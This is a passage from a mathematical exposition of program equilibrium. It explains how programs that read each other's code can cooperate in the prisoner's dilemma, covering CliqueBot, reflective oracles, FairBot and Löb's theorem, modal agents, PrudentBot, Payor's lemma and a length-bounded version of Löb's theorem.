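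The resemblance is fairly superficial, though. A superrational player chooses by comparing payoffs, whereas CliqueBot's response to a copy is hard-coded, as Filan notes. If someone changed the payoff table so that mutual cooperation gave both players nothing, two CliqueBots would still cooperate. The player reasons earlier, when deciding to submit CliqueBot, and uses ordinary equilibrium reasoning that holds the other player's program fixed.

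Being identical is neither sufficient nor necessary for programs to cooperate. Two DefectBots are identical, but both defect. Howard describes two different programs, P and Q, each of which recognises and cooperates with the other but not with a copy of itself. If one player submits P and the other submits Q, they are in a cooperative equilibrium for the same reason as two players who submit CliqueBot.

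The two arguments also differ on what would happen if one player chose differently. On the superrational view, if Row defected, Column would have defected too, because both follow the same reasoning. In the program game, Column's text stays the same, and Column's program defects because Row's text no longer matches it. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), which develops a version of superrationality for games where the players' positions differ, points out that the programs in Tennenholtz's equilibrium match in the game actually played, but would not necessarily have matched if a player had picked another strategy.

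In the prisoner's dilemma, both arguments lead to mutual cooperation, but only the program equilibrium can also support the unequal agreement that gives Row 1.2 and Column 2.4. Rapoport's argument considers only outcomes in which both players make the same choice, and in those outcomes Row never gets less than Column.

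## Programs that compute a best response to each other

CliqueBot and similar programs follow a fixed rule about when to cooperate. A more flexible program would predict the opponent's action and then play a best response, the action with the highest payoff against it. In the prisoner's dilemma this needs no prediction, because defection has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Prediction becomes necessary, and difficult, in games where the best action depends on what the other player does.

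### Copying and opposing

The simplest such game is matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails. Row wins if the choices match, and Column wins if they differ.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row's best response is to copy Column, and Column's best response is to do the opposite of Row. Let Copy be the mirror program, and let Oppose be the program that predicts its opponent's output and outputs the other side of the coin. When they meet, the definitions require

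Copy(Oppose) = Oppose(Copy)

Oppose(Copy) = the opposite of Copy(Oppose).

If Copy and Oppose both halted when run against each other, Copy's definition would make their outputs equal and Oppose's would make them different. So no set of programs that all halt against one another can contain both. This holds however the programs predict each other and however fast the computer is.

Two mirror programs also fail to halt, but for a different reason. Their computation never reaches either of its two consistent answers, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, whereas Copy and Oppose have no consistent answer. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point to a scene with the same structure in *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned from what his opponent expects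 him to think.

One side can predict the other if it has more computing power. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, describe such a gap for finite automata, machines with a fixed, finite memory. Every repeated-game strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play. There may be no automaton that can find that response, but a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, always can. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, note the same limit for programs with access to a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. Such a program can predict any ordinary program but cannot in general predict another program that uses the oracle.

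### Best responses with a default action

Whether a program can always give a best response also depends on what the player does when the program doesn't output an action. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives each player a default action for when the program never halts or outputs something that is not an action. He asks whether a player has a program whose resulting action is a best response against every opposing program.

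For both players, there is a program that gives a best response to every opponent if the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium. The program gives its own text to the opponent's program as input, runs it, and plays a best response to the output. If the opponent's program never halts, neither does this one, so both players take their default actions, which are best responses to each other. In the game of the two friends and the two concerts, for example, the mirror program always gives a best response if both friends go to the second concert by default. Rubinstein finds that no program gives a best response to every opponent if the friends' defaults are different concerts.

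In matching pennies, the default actions favour one player. If they match, Copy always gives Row a best response, because Row wins whether or not Column's program returns an action. Every program Column could submit therefore loses to Copy, so Column has no program that always gives a best response. If the defaults differ, Column has such a program (Oppose) and Row has none. The default actions are an arbitrary addition to the game, as Rubinstein says of his own assumption, but they determine which player can be perfectly rational in this sense.

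Rubinstein doubts that these impossibility results are very informative about the limits of real decision makers. He thinks ordinary limits on time, machine size and computation cause the more interesting difficulties.

### McAfee and Binmore on players as machines

McAfee's 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, avoids the need for prediction. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes McAfee's solution as the same text-comparing CliqueBot as in Howard's article, but expressed in terms of recursion theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute.

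In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), Binmore complained that anyone could easily name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium, each with a serious case behind it. He proposed modelling the players as Turing machines that exchange their code numbers before the game, which amounts to reading each other's programs. He also required that a rational player be able to exploit an opponent's bad play, a requirement that LaVictoire and colleagues quote. He compared a player who could not do this to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play was correct and would have won if his opponents had played correctly too.

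This requirement leads to the problem with Copy and Oppose. Binmore accepted that a universal machine, which can run any program it receives, can predict an opponent. But he wrote, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is, in that sense, an unattainable ideal.

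Howard used the idea of reading an opponent's program to support cooperation, but LaVictoire and colleagues note that Binmore rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

Rubinstein distinguishes rational actions from rational choices of program, which makes the two positions easier to compare. Submitting CliqueBot is a best response when the other player also submits it, even though CliqueBot's action against its copy is not a best response to the copy's action. A program that always gives a best response to the opponent's action has to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, however well it predicts. If rationality means choosing actions this way, Binmore's verdict follows, and Howard's equilibrium is not a counterexample.

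### An oracle that can answer at random

The contradiction between Copy and Oppose disappears if each program's output can be random rather than definite. Suppose Row must play heads as often as Column does, and Column must play heads as often as Row plays tails. Both requirements hold if each plays heads half the time, which is also the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies.

To turn this into a method of prediction, Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that call the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1 and almost surely halts, and a probability p. The oracle's answer, O(M, p), follows three rules.

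- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the answer may be random, with any probability of being 1.

Repeated calls give independent answers, even to the same question.

A program can try to contradict the oracle by querying it about its own output and returning the opposite answer. Suppose M outputs 1 − O(M, ½). If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below ½, M would output 1 more than half the time, and the first rule would require q to be 1. If q were above ½, M would output 1 less than half the time, and the second rule would require q to be 0. So q must be ½, which the third rule allows.

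Matching pennies works in much the same way. Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let R and S be the outputs of Row's and Column's programs when they play each other.

R = O(S, ½)

S = 1 − O(R, ½)

Row plays heads if the oracle's answer is that Column is more likely to play heads, and Column plays the opposite of the move that the oracle indicates is more likely for Row. If Column played heads more than half the time, Row would always play heads, so Column would always play tails. If Column played heads less than half the time, Row would always play tails, so Column would always play heads. Both cases are contradictions, so Column must play heads exactly half the time. Row must do the same, because any imbalance would make Column's choice certain. Both programs call the oracle once and halt.

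For other games with two actions, Fallenstein and colleagues use an auxiliary program E. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, E works out what the player would get from action 1 and from action 0, which may involve running the other player's program. It then outputs 1 with probability

(payoff from action 1 − payoff from action 0 + 1) / 2.

The output of E averages more than ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the player's program can call O(E, ½) and take the action it returns. Running the other player's program doesn't cause an infinite regress, because that program also makes a single call to O and stops.

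### Why the oracle exists, and why no program can replace it

In the example of the program that does the opposite, the required answer is 1 when q is below ½ and 0 when q is above ½. If the oracle could answer only 0 or 1, no value of q would match the required answer. The third rule allows every value between 0 and 1 when q is exactly ½, so q = ½ matches an allowed answer.

The general proof does this for all programs at once. It starts with a table that assigns a probability to every answer and to every program's output. For each such table, the rules determine which tables are acceptable replies. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one table is an acceptable reply to itself, and any such table describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's theorem applies because random answers leave no gaps in the set of acceptable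 replies. Game theorists use the theorem in the same way to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, in which players choose actions at random.

An ordinary program can find suitable answers for a limited list of questions. Suppose the list has n questions, and the programs they concern each call the oracle at most B times, only on questions from the list. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give the right probabilities for the oracle's answers. The matching pennies programs above involve two questions and one call each, so their game has six players.

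No program can do this for every question. Suppose a program T almost surely halted and gave a reflective oracle's answers with the right probabilities. We could then write a program D that calculates how likely T is to answer 1 on the question (D, ½). D works through T's possible coin tosses until it has accounted for at least 90% of the probability, then outputs 0 if the answer 1 makes up more than half of what it has found, and 1 otherwise. This takes finitely many steps, so D always halts. D is also deterministic, so if it outputs 1, T must answer 1 with certainty, but then D would have output 0. If D outputs 0, T must answer 0 with certainty, but then D would have output 1. T therefore cannot exist. D can contradict T because it calculates the probabilities themselves, whereas a program that only calls an oracle sees random answers and cannot tell for certain when the probability is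 exactly ½.

Some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge on the right value, although in general nobody can tell how close the current guess is. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which first proved the result, compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can output "runs forever" while it simulates another program, and switch to "halts" if the simulation ends. The output changes at most once, but while it is "runs forever", it may be wrong.

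A player can therefore stop the approximation and act, but the answer may be wrong. Two players who stop it at different times may also act on different answers. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to programs with more than two possible outputs and show that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

### Good predictors still defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, with action 1 as defection and the standard payoffs divided by 3, defecting yields a payoff 1/3 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. E therefore outputs 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. This is above 1/2, so the oracle must return 1. Both programs defect, and each gets 1 on the original scale.

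Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is an instance of a general result. If all the players' programs find best responses with the same reflective oracle, they play a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, and for every such equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The programs use causal decision theory, which compares actions by their effects while holding the other player's action fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the programs still defect even with the prediction problem solved.

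If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach. In the concert game, both friends go to the first concert under one oracle and to the second under another. A third oracle produces the mixed equilibrium, where each friend goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3.

The result is less bleak for repeated games. Wyeth and colleagues study players who do not know each other's strategies but learn by updating probabilities. Each player must assign positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, and those strategies depend on the others' beliefs. A shared reflective oracle makes such beliefs possible for a class of strategies that includes every computable one. In a known, infinitely repeated game, play then almost surely comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the *repeated* game.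 For a repeated prisoner's dilemma with patient players, these equilibria include both lasting cooperation and permanent defection, and the theorem does not determine which one results. In an older example that Wyeth and colleagues discuss, every strategy punishes a defection by defecting forever, and a player who strongly expects the other to defect in a certain round may defect one round earlier.

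*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach to agents that are part of the world they predict. It defines an oracle for predicting worlds that contain agents using the same oracle, and proves that a consistent one exists.

### Two mirror programs with an oracle

A program can also use a reflective oracle to copy its opponent instead of finding a best response. For example, two programs can each cooperate if the oracle answers that the other is more likely to cooperate than to defect.

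A = O(B, ½)

B = O(A, ½)

Both programs now halt. If either cooperates more than half the time, the other must always cooperate, and then so must the first. If either cooperates less than half the time, both must always defect. Otherwise, each cooperates exactly half the time, and all three outcomes satisfy the rules.

Even when both programs cooperate, this pair is not a program equilibrium. A player could switch to a program that cooperates with probability 0.51. The oracle would then have to return 1, so the other program would always cooperate. The player who switched would get an expected payoff of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49 instead of 2.

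Raising the threshold from ½ to 1 removes this opportunity, because each program then defects against any opponent that cooperates with probability less than 1. The only remaining outcomes are certain cooperation by both and certain defection by both, the two solutions of the original mirror equation. If the oracle produces cooperation, the pair is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that always cooperates gets at most 2, and one who switches to a program that sometimes defects gets at most 1.

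Either outcome can belong to a complete reflective oracle, because the two programs query the oracle only about each other, and Wyeth and colleagues show that consistent answers for such a closed group extend to consistent answers for every program. The text of the two mirror programs does not determine whether they cooperate, so a player would have to know how the oracle answers their queries before deciding whether to submit a mirror program.

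The players must also share the oracle. If Row's oracle answers that mirror programs cooperate and Column's oracle answers that they defect, Row cooperates and gets 0 while Column defects and gets 3. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

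## Cooperating on a proof, with unlimited search

The mirror program runs its opponent and copies the result. FairBot instead looks for a proof, of any length, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

Against simple opponents, FairBot gets the same outcome as the mirror program. If an ordinary deterministic program halts and cooperates when given FairBot's text, a step-by-step record of its run can be turned into a proof that it cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot and CliqueBot. The two designs differ when the opponent's answer depends on their own.

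Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Without the proof, the two programs seem bound to get stuck, as two mirror programs do, because neither seems able to go first. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, says that this looks like an infinite regress. Barasz and colleagues say that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent.

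### Proofs about proofs

A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a program can check any proposed proof. FairBot uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and the steps of a computation, so "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" can be written as a statement of arithmetic.

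Numbers can encode proofs too. For any statement s, the claim that some number encodes a PA proof of s is itself a statement of arithmetic. Logicians write it as □s and read it as "s is provable". As Levine explains, "PA proves s" is a claim we make from outside the system, whereas □s is a sentence that can appear in PA proofs. Three rules connect the two.

- If PA proves s, then PA proves □s.
- PA proves □(s → t) → (□s → □t). If an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
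- PA proves □s → □□s. If s is provable, then it is provable that s is provable.

The statement □s → s means that if PA proves s, then s is true. Anyone who trusts PA believes this for every s, so it is natural to expect PA to prove it for every s. Löb's theorem rules that out:

If PA proves □s → s, then PA proves s.

For example, let s be 0 = 1. If PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

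Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. Let H be a sentence that states its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Then PA proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H. H is therefore provable and true, although the equivalence alone appears to also allow H to be unprovable and false, much as the mirror program's equation x = x has two solutions.

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) gives a short proof of the theorem. Suppose PA proves □s → s. There is a sentence X for which PA proves X ↔ □(X → s), by the same kind of self-reference that lets a program use its own text. PA can then derive the following.

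1. X → (□X → □s), from the definition of X and the second rule.
2. X → □X, because X is equivalent to a statement that something is provable, and the third rule makes such statements provable whenever they are true.
3. X → □s, from lines 1 and 2.
4. X → s, from line 3 and the assumption □s → s.
5. □(X → s), from line 4 and the first rule.
6. X, from line 5 and the definition of X.
7. s, from lines 4 and 6.

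### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let F and G be two versions of FairBot, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that F cooperates with G, B the statement that G cooperates with F, and p the statement that both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues derive p as follows.

1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, and PA can verify this from the source texts.
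2. PA proves □p → (□A and □B), because a proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each.
3. PA proves □p → p, from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA proves p, by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves p, it proves both A and B. F therefore finds a proof that G cooperates, G finds a proof that F cooperates, and both output C. Neither program has to run the other, and the order in which they find their proofs doesn't matter, because whether a proof exists doesn't depend on when a program searches for it.

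The argument does not work for mutual defection. To prove that F defects, PA would have to prove that B has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that even one statement has no proof would prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent. The asymmetry arises because the programs cooperate if they find a proof and defect otherwise. If each program instead defected when there was a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperated, the same four lines, with defection in place of cooperation, would prove that both defect.

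FairBot is also robust to differences in source code, such as an extra space, a reversed if-clause or a different programming language, because the derivation uses only what the programs do. The two programs can also search different proof systems. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that the systems share a part, such as PA, that supports Löb's theorem and can prove that both systems contain it. In their most extreme example, two FairBots cooperate even though one searches PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent and the other searches PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

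### When FairBot can be exploited

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it is unexploitable. Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium if each can detect when no proof exists. A player who submits a different program gets 2 if FairBot cooperates, because that program must also cooperate, and at most 1 if FairBot defects.

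If the opponent is an ordinary program that halts, PA's consistency is enough to rule out a false proof that the opponent outputs C. If the opponent outputs D, the record of its run yields a proof in PA that it does, so a proof that it outputs C would make PA inconsistent.

Soundness matters when the opponent's action depends on an unlimited search. Suppose a FairBot searches for proofs in the system with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and its opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defects. The opponent defects, since PA does not prove 0 = 1. But the false axiom implies that PA proves everything, including 0 = 1, so this FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. It therefore cooperates and gets 0. The false axiom did not stop FairBot from cooperating with other FairBots, but it makes FairBot exploitable.

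### Where the search fails to halt

The most literal way to write FairBot is to check every possible proof in order of length and output C on finding a proof that the opponent cooperates. This search ends after finitely many steps against another FairBot or against CooperateBot, because a proof exists in both cases.

Against DefectBot, there is no proof to find, so the program checks candidates forever. It never reaches the instruction to defect, which applies only if the whole infinite search fails. Checking finitely many candidates cannot establish that failure, because the next one might always be a proof.

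Unlike the mirror program, the literal program therefore halts against its own copy, but it can never output D. If the other player deviates to DefectBot, the literal program runs forever instead of defecting. Under Cooper and colleagues' basic convention, two literal FairBots would still count as an equilibrium, but only because the convention excludes deviations that leave a program running forever.

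One possible repair is for F to search at the same time for a proof that its opponent defects, and to defect if it finds one. This version halts against DefectBot and every other ordinary opponent that halts, since there is always a proof of what such an opponent does. If the opponent never answers, both searches may continue forever. The repair also breaks the first line of the cooperation proof, because a proof that G cooperates no longer guarantees by itself that F does. PA would also have to rule out F finding a proof of G's defection first, and it cannot do so by assuming its own consistency.

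LaVictoire and colleagues instead give the programs an oracle that determines whether a statement is provable. A halting oracle is enough, because a statement is provable exactly when a search for its proof eventually halts. This works even if the opponent also uses an oracle, because the proof search is an ordinary computation. FairBot can still defect against an opponent that cooperates, if PA cannot prove that it does. For example, an opponent that uses the oracle to cooperate exactly when PA is consistent does cooperate, but PA cannot prove this, so FairBot defects.

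No program can implement the oracle, so a player could not submit the full FairBot. FairBot_k searches only proofs of at most k characters, so it always halts. Critch (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to such limited searches.

### Modal agents

FairBot belongs to a family that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent decides what to do from the provability of statements about how its opponent acts, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. Its rule can combine these statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but each must be inside a box. FairBot's rule is

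FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot).

The mirror program uses the same rule without the box, so it is not modal. Because of the box, each pair of modal agents has exactly one consistent outcome.

A finite calculation finds the outcome without looking for proofs. It uses Kripke semantics, a standard method from modal logic, to work through levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □s is true if s is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed statement is true there. The agents' real actions are those the calculation eventually settles on.

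When FairBot plays DefectBot, DefectBot defects at every level. At level 0, the statement "it is provable that DefectBot cooperates" is true by default, so FairBot cooperates. At level 1, FairBot's action depends on level 0, where DefectBot defected, so the statement is false and FairBot defects. The same holds at every higher level, so the outcome is mutual defection.

Two FairBots both cooperate at level 0. At level 1, each cooperates again because the other cooperated at level 0, and so on at every higher level. The levels determine the outcome because each depends only on the ones below it, whereas the mirror program's action depends on itself.

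In logical terms, level 0 describes a situation in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each higher level describes a situation in which one more system in this series, starting with PA, is consistent. PA proves a statement about modal agents if it is true at all levels, and PA+1 proves it if it is true from level 1 upwards. PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can.

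The calculation always ends. Each boxed statement begins as true, and once it becomes false it stays false. Each level is calculated from the one before in the same way, so if two consecutive levels are the same, all later levels will be the same too. With k boxed statements, the values settle by level k. LaVictoire and colleagues have written a Haskell program that does the calculation.

A tournament where players submit modal rules instead of arbitrary programs could thus have a referee that always halts. This does not make FairBot computable, because an opponent in a general program game may not be a modal agent, and no halting procedure can always determine from the source text whether the opponent is one.

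Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent responds in the same way to any two opponents that PA can prove always act alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its own text but defects against a reworded version. Rice's theorem does not rule out modal agents, because they need proofs about only a few particular games and do not have to decide whether two programs are equivalent.

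### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a second condition. It cooperates with X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass, and PrudentBot cooperates with both. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does.

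PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent treats DefectBot because the opponent's action against PrudentBot is not enough to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Suppose an agent considers only how its opponent acts against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with the agent. Its rule cannot distinguish them, so it must cooperate with both. Barasz and colleagues prove this for every modal agent that does not refer to a third program.

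The second condition uses PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The following table shows the outcome at each level, including for a variant of PrudentBot that uses PA for both conditions.

| Match, with the first program's action shown | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
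| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PA-only variant against FairBot | C | D | D |

FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot at level 0 makes the variant defect against FairBot from level 1 onwards. Proofs in PA+1 don't depend on level 0, so PrudentBot can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The variant also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so it fails to cooperate with itself. Using a stronger system than PA+1 for the second condition is safe and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents.

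PrudentBot also requires that its opponent actually defect against DefectBot. The literal version of FairBot runs forever against DefectBot and never defects, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot only if the oracle or something else ends the search. Barasz and colleagues found PrudentBot only after two of them had written a program to evaluate modal agents.

Gauthier and Danielson disagreed about whether a program *should* exploit CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues argue that objections to exploiting it come from imagining CooperateBot as a trusting person. They describe someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. One can write the payoffs as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading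 it. If a player did care about the other side's welfare, the payoffs would be different and the game might no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument is reasonable for viruses and rocks, but it has little bearing on whether cooperation is stable. Two PrudentBots get 2 each, as do two FairBots, and both pairs are equilibria. The second condition helps only if the other player submits a program that cooperates unconditionally, which is a poor choice against PrudentBot because it gets 0.

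No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues define TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It defects against PrudentBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. They also describe opponents that are harder to dismiss as perverse, slower versions of FairBot whose cooperation can be proved only in systems far stronger than PA. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with some of these, even though both sides would benefit.

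### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem makes the cooperation proof short, but the proof of the theorem itself depends on the artificial sentence X. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), a post by Andrew Critch, uses a lemma of James Payor's that avoids it:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof takes six lines.

1. x → (□x → x), by ordinary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 and the first two rules for the box.
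3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 and the first rule.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that verifying that it will cooperate is enough to make it cooperate. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it can verify that it is trustworthy. Line 4 shows that the group is trustworthy, line 5 that it can verify this, and line 6 that it cooperates.

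Line 4 is also the assumption of Löb's theorem, so the theorem could finish the proof from there. The lemma starts from a stronger assumption but does not need the third rule for the box. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, a much wider class than the logics in which Löb's theorem holds. Critch estimates that a proof of group cooperation takes about six lines with the lemma, compared with about 18 if one has to prove Löb's theorem first.

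The lemma suggests a different rule for cooperating. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. The new rule looks for a proof that *if* its own cooperation is provable, its opponent cooperates. With A for "this program cooperates" and B for "its opponent cooperates", the rules are

FairBot: A ↔ □B

Payor's rule: A ↔ □(□A → B).

In Critch's version for groups, each member cooperates if it can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would be enough to make everyone cooperate. Payor also describes a version in which one shared procedure does the checking for all the members, which simplifies the logic but makes the group easier to manipulate.

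An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a program that could prove its own cooperation unprovable would satisfy the new rule and cooperate with anyone, even DefectBot. This doesn't happen because PA can't prove that anything is unprovable. One contributor to the discussion of Critch's post suspected that the construction works because two oddities cancel each other out.

With unlimited search in PA, the two rules produce the same actions. If □B holds, then □(□A → B) follows at once, so Payor's rule cooperates whenever FairBot would. Conversely, if Payor's rule cooperates, there is a proof of □A → B. Its cooperation is therefore provable, and combining that with the proof of □A → B gives a proof of B. Payor's rule is therefore unexploitable if PA is sound, just as FairBot is. Also like FairBot, it can fail to halt, because a literal search for its proof runs forever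 against DefectBot.

Payor later acknowledged that the mechanism resembles Löb's theorem more than he had thought. The case for the new rule depends on settings where the equivalence fails. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski (2025) argues that Löb's theorem has no good counterpart for uncertain beliefs. In PA, proving that s is true if it is provable is enough to prove s, but a person can be confident that their estimate of the chance of rain is accurate and still think rain unlikely. Demski also finds cooperation based on Löb's theorem too sensitive to which proof system each side uses. This is less of a problem for FairBot, which tolerates quite different systems, than for designs like PrudentBot, where replacing PA+1 with PA turns cooperation into defection. Demski considers Payor's lemma a more promising basis for reasoning with probabilities, but does not have a decision procedure that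 uses it this way.

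## Proof search cut off at a finite length

FairBot with an unlimited search can never defect, because it would first have to finish checking infinitely many texts. FairBot_k avoids this problem by checking only the texts of at most k characters. It cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

FairBot_k always halts because it has finitely many candidate proofs to check, and each check takes finite time. The proofs refer to the opponent's program, but FairBot_k never runs it, so an opponent that would run forever cannot delay the search. A sound system has no proof that such an opponent cooperates, so FairBot_k defects against it.

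The number of texts grows exponentially with k. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) prints code for the search that uses Python's 100 printable characters, which gives slightly more than 100ᵏ texts. If k is 10, that is about 10²⁰ texts, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,200 years. Increasing k by 1 multiplies the time by 100. The search is finite, so FairBot_k is certain to halt, but this literal version would take too long to be useful.

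### Why cooperation looks doubtful

Suppose two copies of FairBot_k play each other. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, both find it and cooperate. If there is no such proof, both searches fail and both programs defect, so the statement that they cooperate is false. Both outcomes are consistent, as they were for two mirror programs, but FairBot_k always halts, so exactly one of them occurs for each value of k.

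For very small k, it is defection. Ten characters are too few even to state that the opponent cooperates, so two copies of FairBot_10 defect. (FairBot_10 also defects against CooperateBot, and gets 3 by accident.)

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what the program would do when k is large. After five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would still run out and the program would defect. The most common reason was that the proof would have to show that the opponent finds a proof, which shows that the first program finds a proof, and so on, and no finite text could contain this regress.

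A proof about what the opponent does can use the general fact, evident from the opponent's text, that the opponent's search succeeds whenever a short enough proof exists. It does not have to replay that search. The length limit rules out a step-by-step record of the opponent's run, because the run checks about 100ᵏ texts and the record would be far longer than k characters. Two programs with equal step budgets could not simulate each other to the end for much the same reason.

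### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate if their proof search is unlimited, but it doesn't bound the length of the proof. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues wrote that length-limited versions of the theorem were well known among logicians, and that all their results would hold for programs with suitable limits. But according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, some readers objected to methods such as halting oracles and worried that not all the results would carry over to finite computations.

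In a post on his website, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people expected the limited programs to cooperate too, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. This made him suspicious, since a claim can be hard to write up because it is false. The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied length-limited statements of consistency, but his results did not quite apply, because programs like FairBot_k refer to the lengths of the proofs written about them.

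Critch proved a suitable theorem in 2016, which he calls the parametric bounded Löb theorem. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (Critch, 2019). Let S be the proof system, let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let Prov(m, s) mean that the statement s has a proof in S of at most m characters. Let f be a computable, increasing function that gives a length limit for each k. The theorem is as follows.

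If S proves Prov(f(k), p(k)) → p(k) for every k above some number k₁, then there is a number k₂ such that S proves p(k) for every k above k₂.

It has four conditions. Here lg k is the base-2 logarithm of k, roughly the number of binary digits in k.

- S can express every computable function, and can introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- S can write the number k in at most a fixed multiple of lg k characters. Decimal notation does this, but writing k as a row of k strokes does not.
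- S can check its own proofs economically. For any proof of m characters, there is another proof, of at most e × m characters for some constant e, that the first one is valid.
- f(k) grows faster than lg k.

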